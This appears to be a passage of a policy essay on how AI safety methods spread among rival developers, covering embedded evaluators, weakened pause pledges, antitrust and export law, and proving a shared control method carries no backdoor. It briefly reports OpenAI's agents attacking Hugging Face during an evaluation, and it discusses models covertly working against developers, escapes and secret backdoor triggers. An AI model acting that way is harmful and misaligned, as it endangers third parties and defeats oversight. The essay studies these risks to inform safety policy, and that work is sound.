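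Embedded evaluators are a more demanding measure. They are outside researchers who work inside a company, observe its models during training, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admit them. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access".

Anthropic named its first evaluator six days later, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). It chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and said that it and Accenture would each probably invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that some evaluators have argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

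The companies then bargained over the terms. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings without editorial control. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. They feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic's position seemed to have softened.

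A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings about risks, and METR can dispute a redaction in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, works on one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

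OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes what each will do. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A six-person team from Apollo will spend four months assessing whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether anyone would notice. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

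These are substantial investigations by capable people. The researchers who examined OpenAI's systems after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). But the new access is much more limited than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only with OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence, although it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

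Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the announcement a retreat from Altman's promise. They may have a grievance, but the published terms support their claim. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Anthropic has carried out much of its commitment with one evaluator, and OpenAI has carried out a weaker version of what it promised to match. Anthropic gave METR access 33 days after the pledge, and OpenAI took 65 days to announce its pilots.

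Public pressure probably made OpenAI willing to promise something, and Anthropic's example probably determined what it promised. Altman's promise came on the same day as Anthropic's and borrowed its central idea, but both followed a summer of alarming incidents. OpenAI's announcement also cites its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that California sued OpenAI over its safety record in the week of the announcement. The lawsuit can hardly have started the programme, because the companies were already negotiating with evaluators in early October.

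### Promises that depend on what rivals do

A careless competitor can also weaken another developer's safety promises. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety policy, published in April 2025, requires strong safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability in areas such as biology. However, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must confirm that real-world risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

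The argument for this clause is sensible for misuse but much weaker for accidents. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by withholding the same help, and it loses customers. But an escape by OpenAI's AI would be dangerous even if a rival's AI may also escape, because each adds its own chance of catastrophe.

The clause also means that one hold-out can make the adopters less careful. Suppose the three adopters in the five-project calculation respond to the hold-out's release by relaxing their precautions, and the risk from each rises from 2% to 4%. They are still much safer than the hold-out, but the total risk rises from 15% to 20%.

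The Chinese company DeepSeek provided a possible trigger in December 2025, when it released its model v3.2 with documentation that mentioned no pre-release safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* acknowledges that DeepSeek may have run tests without reporting them, and that this model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. But DeepSeek published the weights, so anyone could remove the safeguards. Transformer argues that such releases strengthen the case for American companies to cut corners too.

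In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a more important promise, which was to pause if it could not provide adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0 of its policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It also said that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards.

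Some people who want stricter safety support the second reason. The top level of the security scale ailabwatch uses, SL5, is meant to resist even the most capable states. According to ailabwatch, real assurance of safety would require SL5, but even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt it alone while less careful companies are rushing.

The first reason creates a problem if every company adopts the same rule. At most one company can have a significant lead, so the promise to pause would bind at most one. If the leaders are only weeks apart, it may bind none. Each company can then honestly say it would stop if the others did, while all of them keep going.

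The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. These are four of the six companies whose policies contained conditions for halting both deployment and development. The index also says that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stop together under verifiable terms.

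Companies still make large sacrifices when they see a danger in their own systems. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview two months after it dropped its pledge, and OpenAI paused a major training run in the summer of 2026. But companies have become unwilling to make advance commitments that hold whatever their rivals do. A safe project could therefore persuade a rival to stop for a few weeks by showing the rival a fault in its own model, but the project should not count on the rival's promise to stop for as long as the repair takes.

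### The companies that score lowest

The safety index compares nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven experts graded the companies using evidence collected up to June 2026. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but its panel was independent and included researchers with different specialities. Two of the six areas are especially relevant to the difference between cheap and costly measures. Information sharing includes publishing how a model should behave and reporting incidents. Existential safety covers a company's plan for keeping very capable AI under control and its research on how to do so.

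| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Existential safety | Overall grade since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | D+ | Same |
| OpenAI | C | B− | D+ | Down |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− | D | Same |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F | Up |
| Z.ai | D− | D | F | Down |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D | F | Same |
| xAI | F | D | F | Down |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | Down |
| Mistral | F | D− | F | New |

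Over these six months, one company's grade rose and four fell. If safety practices were spreading steadily, the companies at the bottom should have been catching up. Meta did improve, partly by publishing a fuller policy. The trend is only rough evidence, because six months is a short time and the institute added two indicators.

Every company scored better on information sharing than on existential safety, partly because publishing a document costs less than controlling a very capable AI. Nobody yet has a proven method for controlling such an AI, either, so even a company willing to pay for one could not buy it. A solution would remove that obstacle. The low grades on existential safety are therefore weaker evidence of how rivals would treat a working solution than the low grades on information sharing, where rivals could have copied what Anthropic publishes.

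Some of the low grades may reflect how little the companies disclose more than how dangerous they are. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the institute's survey, and a company that tests its models privately gets little credit for it. But disclosing little is also a problem, because rivals that see no evidence that a company is careful will assume it isn't.

### A minimum standard from defences already in use

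In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that safeguards against misuse differed greatly among four leading models. To close the gap, it proposed a minimum standard that sets out a range of known attacks every frontier model should withstand. FAR.AI built the standard entirely from defences that at least one developer already uses in its products.

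This makes it hard for a company to object that the standard is impossible to meet or would ruin any business that met it. A government could require the standard for any AI it buys, or use it to decide which models most need further testing. FAR.AI cautions that a model that meets the standard may still be insecure, because testers try only some of the possible attacks. A model that falls short has a fault that other developers already know how to fix.

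The finding suggests that publishing defences is not enough to get them adopted. According to FAR.AI, public descriptions of the necessary defences already existed, yet some of the four models still lacked adequate protection. The companies with the strongest safeguards had spent more than a year building them in layers. A competitor that reads about a defence still needs engineers, computing power and time to make it work, and it may prefer to use them to build a more capable model.

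A safe project could use such a standard to spread its own method. Once the project runs the method in a commercial product, the method becomes something a peer already does, and the standard could include it. That would give the project more influence than publishing a paper would. But this only works for measures that somebody is willing to adopt first. A precaution so burdensome that even the safest company will not take it alone, such as SL5 or a long pause, never enters the standard.

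FAR.AI's standard also concerns misuse, which outsiders can measure by attacking the model. A test for a hidden tendency to seek power would be much harder to write. Without such a test, a company could claim to have installed the safe project's method, and outsiders would have no good way to check.

### What customers can see

Companies would adopt safety methods faster if customers paid for them, but customers rarely see the worst faults.

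Suppose one model does something dangerous once in ten million uses, and a safer one does so once in a hundred million. A business that uses its model a million times a year has about a 10% chance of seeing such a failure with the first model and a 1% chance with the second. After a year, about nine in ten customers of the more dangerous model have seen nothing wrong, so they have no reason to switch, let alone pay more. They would learn which model was worse after a catastrophe, but by then it would be too late for the market to correct anything.

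Some of the worst failures also happen where customers don't see them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. A business might find the company's chatbot entirely reliable and still be in danger from what the company does in its lab.

Customers also cannot easily compare developers' safety claims. FAR.AI observes that developers have mostly described their safeguards in their own terms and compared each model with its predecessor, which shows whether a company is improving but not whether a competitor's model is safer. Independent scores could help, as crash tests help people choose cars. But a safer car protects its buyer, whereas a business that buys the safer AI is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by anyone else's. Most of the benefit of its choice goes to other people, so even a well-informed customer may pay only for the safety that benefits itself.

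The largest customers can encourage or discourage safety. Governments could refuse to buy AI that fails a minimum safety standard. But when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, Anthropic lost the contract because it would not drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The case shows that a large buyer can make a safety commitment expensive, and that a company will sometimes keep the commitment anyway. It doesn't show that armies want an AI they can't control, because those limits concern misuse by the customer. An army would probably value an AI that reliably obeys.

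Public scandal may do more than customer choice to get rivals to adopt safety measures. The Hugging Face attack led to outside investigations and renewed demands for regulation, and it helped make embedded evaluators seem necessary. But the threat of scandal gives a company a motive to control who finds out about its failures as well as to make its AI safer, which helps explain the long argument over what evaluators may publish.

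### Cheap measures, costly ones and the missing data

AI companies fairly often copy measures that impose little burden. A competitor's example can prompt others to start within days, as Altman's promise did, but companies that would not have chosen a measure seem to adopt it because of pressure from governments and the public. Copies also tend to be weaker than the original. Burdensome measures spread as promises, which companies then weaken as the time to keep them approaches and their rivals show no sign of stopping.

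In the five-project calculation, the total risk is 34% if none of the other four projects adopts the method and 8% if all of them do. If each has a 60% chance of adopting it, which is roughly the share of the Seoul signatories with a published policy, the total risk is 19%. If only half of those that adopt the method carry it out, the total rises to 27%, and most of the possible benefit is lost. The real adoption rate for a solution to the control problem could be higher than 60%, because the method would protect the adopter's own staff and business from a danger it might by then take seriously. It could also be lower, because a frontier safety policy is much easier to adopt than a new way of training an AI.

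Better records could narrow this range. For a dozen specific safeguards, researchers would need to know when each company first ran it, how much staff time and computing it took, how long it delayed a release, and whether the company later weakened it. They could then compare the dates with competitors' publications, scandals and new laws. If companies adopt a safeguard equally quickly whether or not a law covers them, imitation is probably the main cause. A jump in adoption just before a legal deadline would probably mean that pressure mattered more.

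Embedded evaluators could collect much of this, but they would need permission to examine how a company makes decisions. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments at OpenAI covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

An experiment could measure how much extra customers will pay for safety. Researchers would offer business buyers a choice between two models of similar ability and price, and show a random half of the buyers an independent safety score for each model. If half the uninformed buyers choose the safer model, about 1,600 buyers in each group would be enough to reliably detect a rise to 55% among the informed buyers. The researchers could then raise the price of the safer model until the difference between the groups disappeared. This would give an estimate of how large a safety tax customers will cover. A company would have to pay the rest from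 its own funds, either voluntarily or because the law required it.

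## Whether law, secrecy and distrust let help pass between rivals

A rival may want the safe project's method and still not get it. Competition law limits what competitors may agree on, export rules limit what they may send abroad, and each side may doubt what the other says about its own AI. A project that lacks the method because of an export ban is as dangerous as one that refused it.

### What competitors may agree on

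In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. Some agreements, such as price fixing, are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that an agreement among AI developers to slow down could be illegal per se because it limits what competitors produce. If a court saw it as a "naked" restraint, with no purpose except to restrict output, the firm doubts that any safety justification would make it legal.

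The Supreme Court heard a similar argument in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, and claimed that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court did not accept that competition itself was the danger. AI developers who agree to delay their models because racing is unsafe would make much the same claim. They might have better evidence, but they could not count on a court to consider it.

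Section 1 applies only to agreements. A company that delays its own model, or publishes a safety method for anyone to use, acts alone and faces little risk under it. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) shows how easily a company can go from acting alone to making an agreement. OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Stopping might count as OpenAI's own decision, but the other project would have to agree to the assistance, and a court could then see the whole arrangement as a deal between competitors to restrict output. The clause is so vague about when it applies that OpenAI may never have to carry it out. But if a rival did make such an offer to the safe project, lawyers would have to approve it first.

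Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares the kinds of information that developers might exchange. Together with Felstead's account, it suggests roughly this order:

| Joint work | Risk under American competition law |
|---|---|
| Reports of incidents, attacks and weaknesses, with ways to defend against them | Low, if they leave out prices, output and business plans |
| Tests of each other's released models | Low |
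| Tests of unreleased models | Less certain |
| Common standards and conditions for release | Close to the line |
| An agreed delay | High |

A control method belongs near the top of the table if the safe project can explain it without discussing its next model. It belongs lower if the explanation reveals what that model can do, how much its training costs or when it will be released, because competitors could use those facts to coordinate their plans.

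Careful companies might also use common conditions to exclude others. A single developer may be free to refuse customers who also buy from a project that failed an audit, but if several developers agree to refuse them, a court might treat this as a boycott. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a blog post from July 2026, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether a competitor's model passes. The post also cites an argument that Project Glasswing may break the Sherman Act because its members share sensitive information and have exclusive access to a powerful model.

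### Safe harbours and the official response

Fear of a lawsuit can stop companies from cooperating even when they would win the case. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models, and Felstead suspects that worry about regulators may have been the reason. A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can usually collect three times the harm. For qualifying joint research, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces this to the actual harm and guarantees that courts will use the rule of reason. But the act does not cover agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress could extend it to pauses that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, if they are limited in time and open to review. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber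 threats.

Even without Congress, the government can give companies guidance on which collaborations are safe. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used to publish guidelines on this, but they withdrew them in December 2024. They asked the public for views on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department gives its view of a particular plan.

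In September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace of development and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's reply that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. Their objection is strong against a plan in which the largest companies jointly decide how fast everyone may go, but much weaker against a safety method that the safe project also gives to newcomers.

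OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company needed no waiver for the safety talks it was already holding with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He and Amodei may not disagree, since Amodei wanted the companies to coordinate their pace as well. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance, according to Mondaq. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

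Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a much narrower bill, which would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, relaying a Bloomberg report, adds that lawmakers had included the bill in the annual defence bill. Information about loss of control could include much of what the safe project wants to tell its American rivals. But a law about sharing information would probably not protect an agreement to slow down.

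Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One expert doubted that the authorities may weigh safety against competition at all, citing the engineers' case. Another noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition.

Guidance tells companies what the agencies intend to do, but unlike an exemption, it would not stop private plaintiffs from suing. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a proposed class action that AI subscribers filed on 18 September, six days after Amodei published his proposal. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI development, and cite Amodei's essay and other executives' public support for it. The plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous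 but say the alleged agreement is still unlawful. If public support for a proposal is enough to attract a lawsuit, cautious lawyers will advise their clients to say less to one another.

Competition law is therefore a serious obstacle to an agreed slowdown but only a small one to giving away a control method. Companies also seem willing to accept some legal risk when it benefits them. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) mentions a report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese actors from copying their models. They had no exemption, and the acting head of the antitrust division said only that his team was monitoring such matters.

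### Secrets and borders

Trade secret law protects information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If the safe project publishes its method, it permanently loses that protection. It can instead show the method to selected rivals under a confidentiality agreement, but then it has to detect any breach and go to court over it. The project may also need its partners' permission to share the method. Microsoft, for example, owns about 27% of OpenAI and has rights to its intellectual property until 2032, according to *The "Safety" Cartel*. A partner that paid for those rights may not want competitors to get the same knowledge for free.

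Sending help abroad is harder. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) notes that researchers may already have to check a foreign partner's name against sanctions lists, and their subject against the Commerce Control List, an American list of goods and technologies subject to export controls. The list includes some encryption software, so a tool doesn't have to be a weapon to be on it.

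American export rules generally exempt published information, but they can treat a private technical explanation to a foreign engineer as an export. The safe project might therefore be free to publish its method to the whole world but need a licence to help one Chinese company install it. This is backwards for safety, because publication makes the method available to every reckless developer, while a foreign developer can get the unwritten know-how that makes it work only through private contact.

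The United States restricts China's access to the most advanced chips to preserve its own advantage in AI. As a side effect, safety methods that need a lot of computing, such as constant monitoring, are more of a burden for Chinese developers who are short of chips. If the safe project wants these developers to adopt its method, it should try to design one that needs little computing and is quick to install.

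### The problem of proof

Even if the law permits the transfer and the safe project offers its method for free, the rival has to consider that the offer may be a trick. The safe project would gain if the rival wasted six months on a useless method, and even more if the rival installed one with a backdoor, a hidden weakness that only its maker knows how to use.

A fairly small suspicion can be enough to make the rival refuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rival's AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. A genuine method would cut this to 2%, while a sabotaged one would raise it to 50%. If the rival thinks the method is sabotaged with probability *q*, its risk after adoption is

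0.02(1 − *q*) + 0.5*q*.

This is below 10% only if *q* is below about 17%. A rival that puts the chance of sabotage at 20% should therefore turn down the method, even though it would probably make the rival five times safer.

The rival cannot rule out a backdoor by testing, because the backdoor may respond only to a secret trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possible triggers, and a billion tests would cover one in every hundred billion.

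A rival can protect itself better by refusing the finished software and having its own staff rebuild the method from written instructions, using its own data. Hiding a weakness is much harder in a procedure that the rival's engineers have to understand at every step. But written instructions reveal more than finished software does about how the safe project builds its AI. The rival therefore wants more detail than the safe project wants to share, and each of the usual compromises solves only part of the problem.

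They can hire an outside auditor, who sees the whole method, tries it on the rival's model and reports only whether it is sound. Suppose the rival starts with a 30% suspicion of sabotage, and the auditor always approves genuine methods but catches 90% of sabotaged ones. After the auditor approves the method, the remaining suspicion is

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) = 4%,

which is low enough for the rival to adopt it. If the auditor catches only half of the sabotaged methods, the suspicion falls to 18%, and the rival should still refuse. So the auditor has to be very good, and both sides have to trust it with their secrets. Anthropic does not show the architecture of its models even to METR's embedded team. Between the United States and China, the auditor would probably have to be a mixed group, since neither country would rely on the other's experts.

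In a joint test, the rival can plant a fault in a copy of one of its old models, let the safe project apply its method, and then check whether the fault is gone. The rival learns whether the method works without learning how. But the safe project has to work directly on the rival's model, and a method can remove the planted fault and still leave a backdoor behind.

Staged disclosure limits what each side can lose at once. The safe project might first publish its results, then repair an old model, then hand over the instructions, and finally send engineers. The rival would respond at each stage, perhaps by reporting its own failures. If either side cheats, the other stops. This works best when the information is valuable in small pieces, but some methods may be useless until complete, or so simple that the first hint reveals the rest. Stages also take time, and a developer that expects to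 finish its AI in two months may not wait for the last stage.

Mathematical proofs may eventually help. Bucknall and colleagues discuss audits whose reported results other people can check, and methods for confirming that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset. One tool for this is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The safe project could use one to prove that it trained its AI by the procedure it described, while keeping its data private. This would not show that the procedure makes an AI safe. Formal verification, which proves that a system meets a precise specification, comes closer to showing safety, but Bucknall and colleagues call the existing methods inadequate for language models and for complex agents that interact with people.

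### The locks on nuclear weapons

Rival states have faced this problem before. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It did so because an accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans and started a war.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined this transfer and several later ones in a 2024 study. Drawing on his work, Bucknall and colleagues give two reasons for the early success. Both sides could see the benefit of preventing an accident, and the first locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons. The Soviets could build their own version from the general idea, so they did not have to trust American equipment.

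Later safety technology was more complicated, and sharing it depended more on the people involved. After the Cold War, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together for years on protecting Russia's nuclear weapons and materials. China in the 1990s and Pakistan in the early 2000s did not receive the American locks. To share a complicated device, experts have to explain what they learned by experience as well as hand over a diagram. Those explanations bring them close to secrets about the weapon itself, so they are unlikely to give them without a history of working together. American and Russian scientists had that history, but contacts between American and Chinese weapons laboratories ended in 1999 amid accusations of espionage. Pakistan accepted other American help with nuclear security, but its officials worried that American locks might contain a backdoor, a secret switch to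 disable the weapons.

If the safe project's solution is a simple idea, such as the sentence or two used in inoculation prompting, the project may be able to explain it to a rival state and let that state's engineers implement it. If the solution depends on hundreds of details that only its inventors understand, they may have to work with the rival's engineers for months. Governments would need to have allowed those people to meet long before.

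The comparison is too optimistic in other ways. A method that makes an AI reliable usually makes it more useful too, and may help its owner build a better one, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. Engineers can also test a lock by trying to open it, but nobody can try every situation in which an AI might misbehave. The United States was dealing with one government that already had a large arsenal and controlled it closely. A method that reaches one AI company can spread to many others, including some that could not otherwise have built a powerful AI they trusted.

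Safety methods are easier to share for AI than for nuclear weapons in one respect. The safe project can describe its method in text and code, which a rival can adapt to its own system. Nuclear engineers have to fit a physical lock to a particular warhead, so they need to know a good deal about the warhead's design.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the precedent to China. The United States may again want, for its own benefit, to make a competitor safer, but it has to avoid advancing Chinese AI in the process. RAND therefore suggests that it may be safer to discuss procedures for managing risk and reporting incidents than technical matters. Limiting talks to procedures would protect secrets well, but it would leave out the control method, which would lower the risk most in the case considered here.

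### What rival states could work on together

Bucknall and colleagues ask more precisely which technical work is dangerous to share. They consider whether cooperation would advance AI in general, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They apply these questions to four areas where people have proposed or begun cooperation.

| Area | Example | Main dangers |
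|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing a developer used | Inspectors may see too much, and a partner may plant a flaw that lets it cheat |
| Protocols | Agreeing what counts as an AI incident | States may push standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner may misuse the computers or insert a backdoor |
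| Evaluations | Testing what a model can do | Methods that bring out a model's full ability may also improve it, and some tests involve military secrets |

They find protocols and verification more suitable than the other areas. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Verification can confirm a claim without revealing anything else, and the two states can agree in advance what inspectors may see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. To stop a partner from hiding a flaw in the checking software, the states could develop the software in public and pay anyone who finds a flaw.

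The ranking is a judgement about risks, and Bucknall and colleagues do not try to measure benefits or assess alignment methods as a separate area. They suggest that a state could share a technique that reliably stops an AI from copying and improving itself without approval, if the technique reduces global risk and reveals no commercial or military secrets. A solution to the control problem would easily meet the first condition, but whether it could meet the second depends on how far the safe project can separate it from the rest of its work.

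Verification could make it easier for one state to share a control method with another. Suppose the United States fears that China would immediately use the method to train a much larger AI. If inspectors could confirm how much computing power each side was using, the United States could make its help conditional on a limit on computing power.

American and Chinese researchers already cooperate a good deal. In 2017 China overtook Britain as American researchers' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety papers, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author. Their governments have cooperated much less. They held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

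On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned their next exchange by November. An incident channel fits the advice of RAND and of Bucknall and colleagues, since a government can warn another about an escaped AI without explaining how its own AI works. The channel could not be used to share a control method, but the officials and engineers who use it would get to know one another.

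Such contacts are easy to lose. China and the United States opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing about ten years ago. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. In July 2026 NTI and two Chinese organisations held an unofficial dialogue at the centre between experts from both countries to keep the two sides talking.
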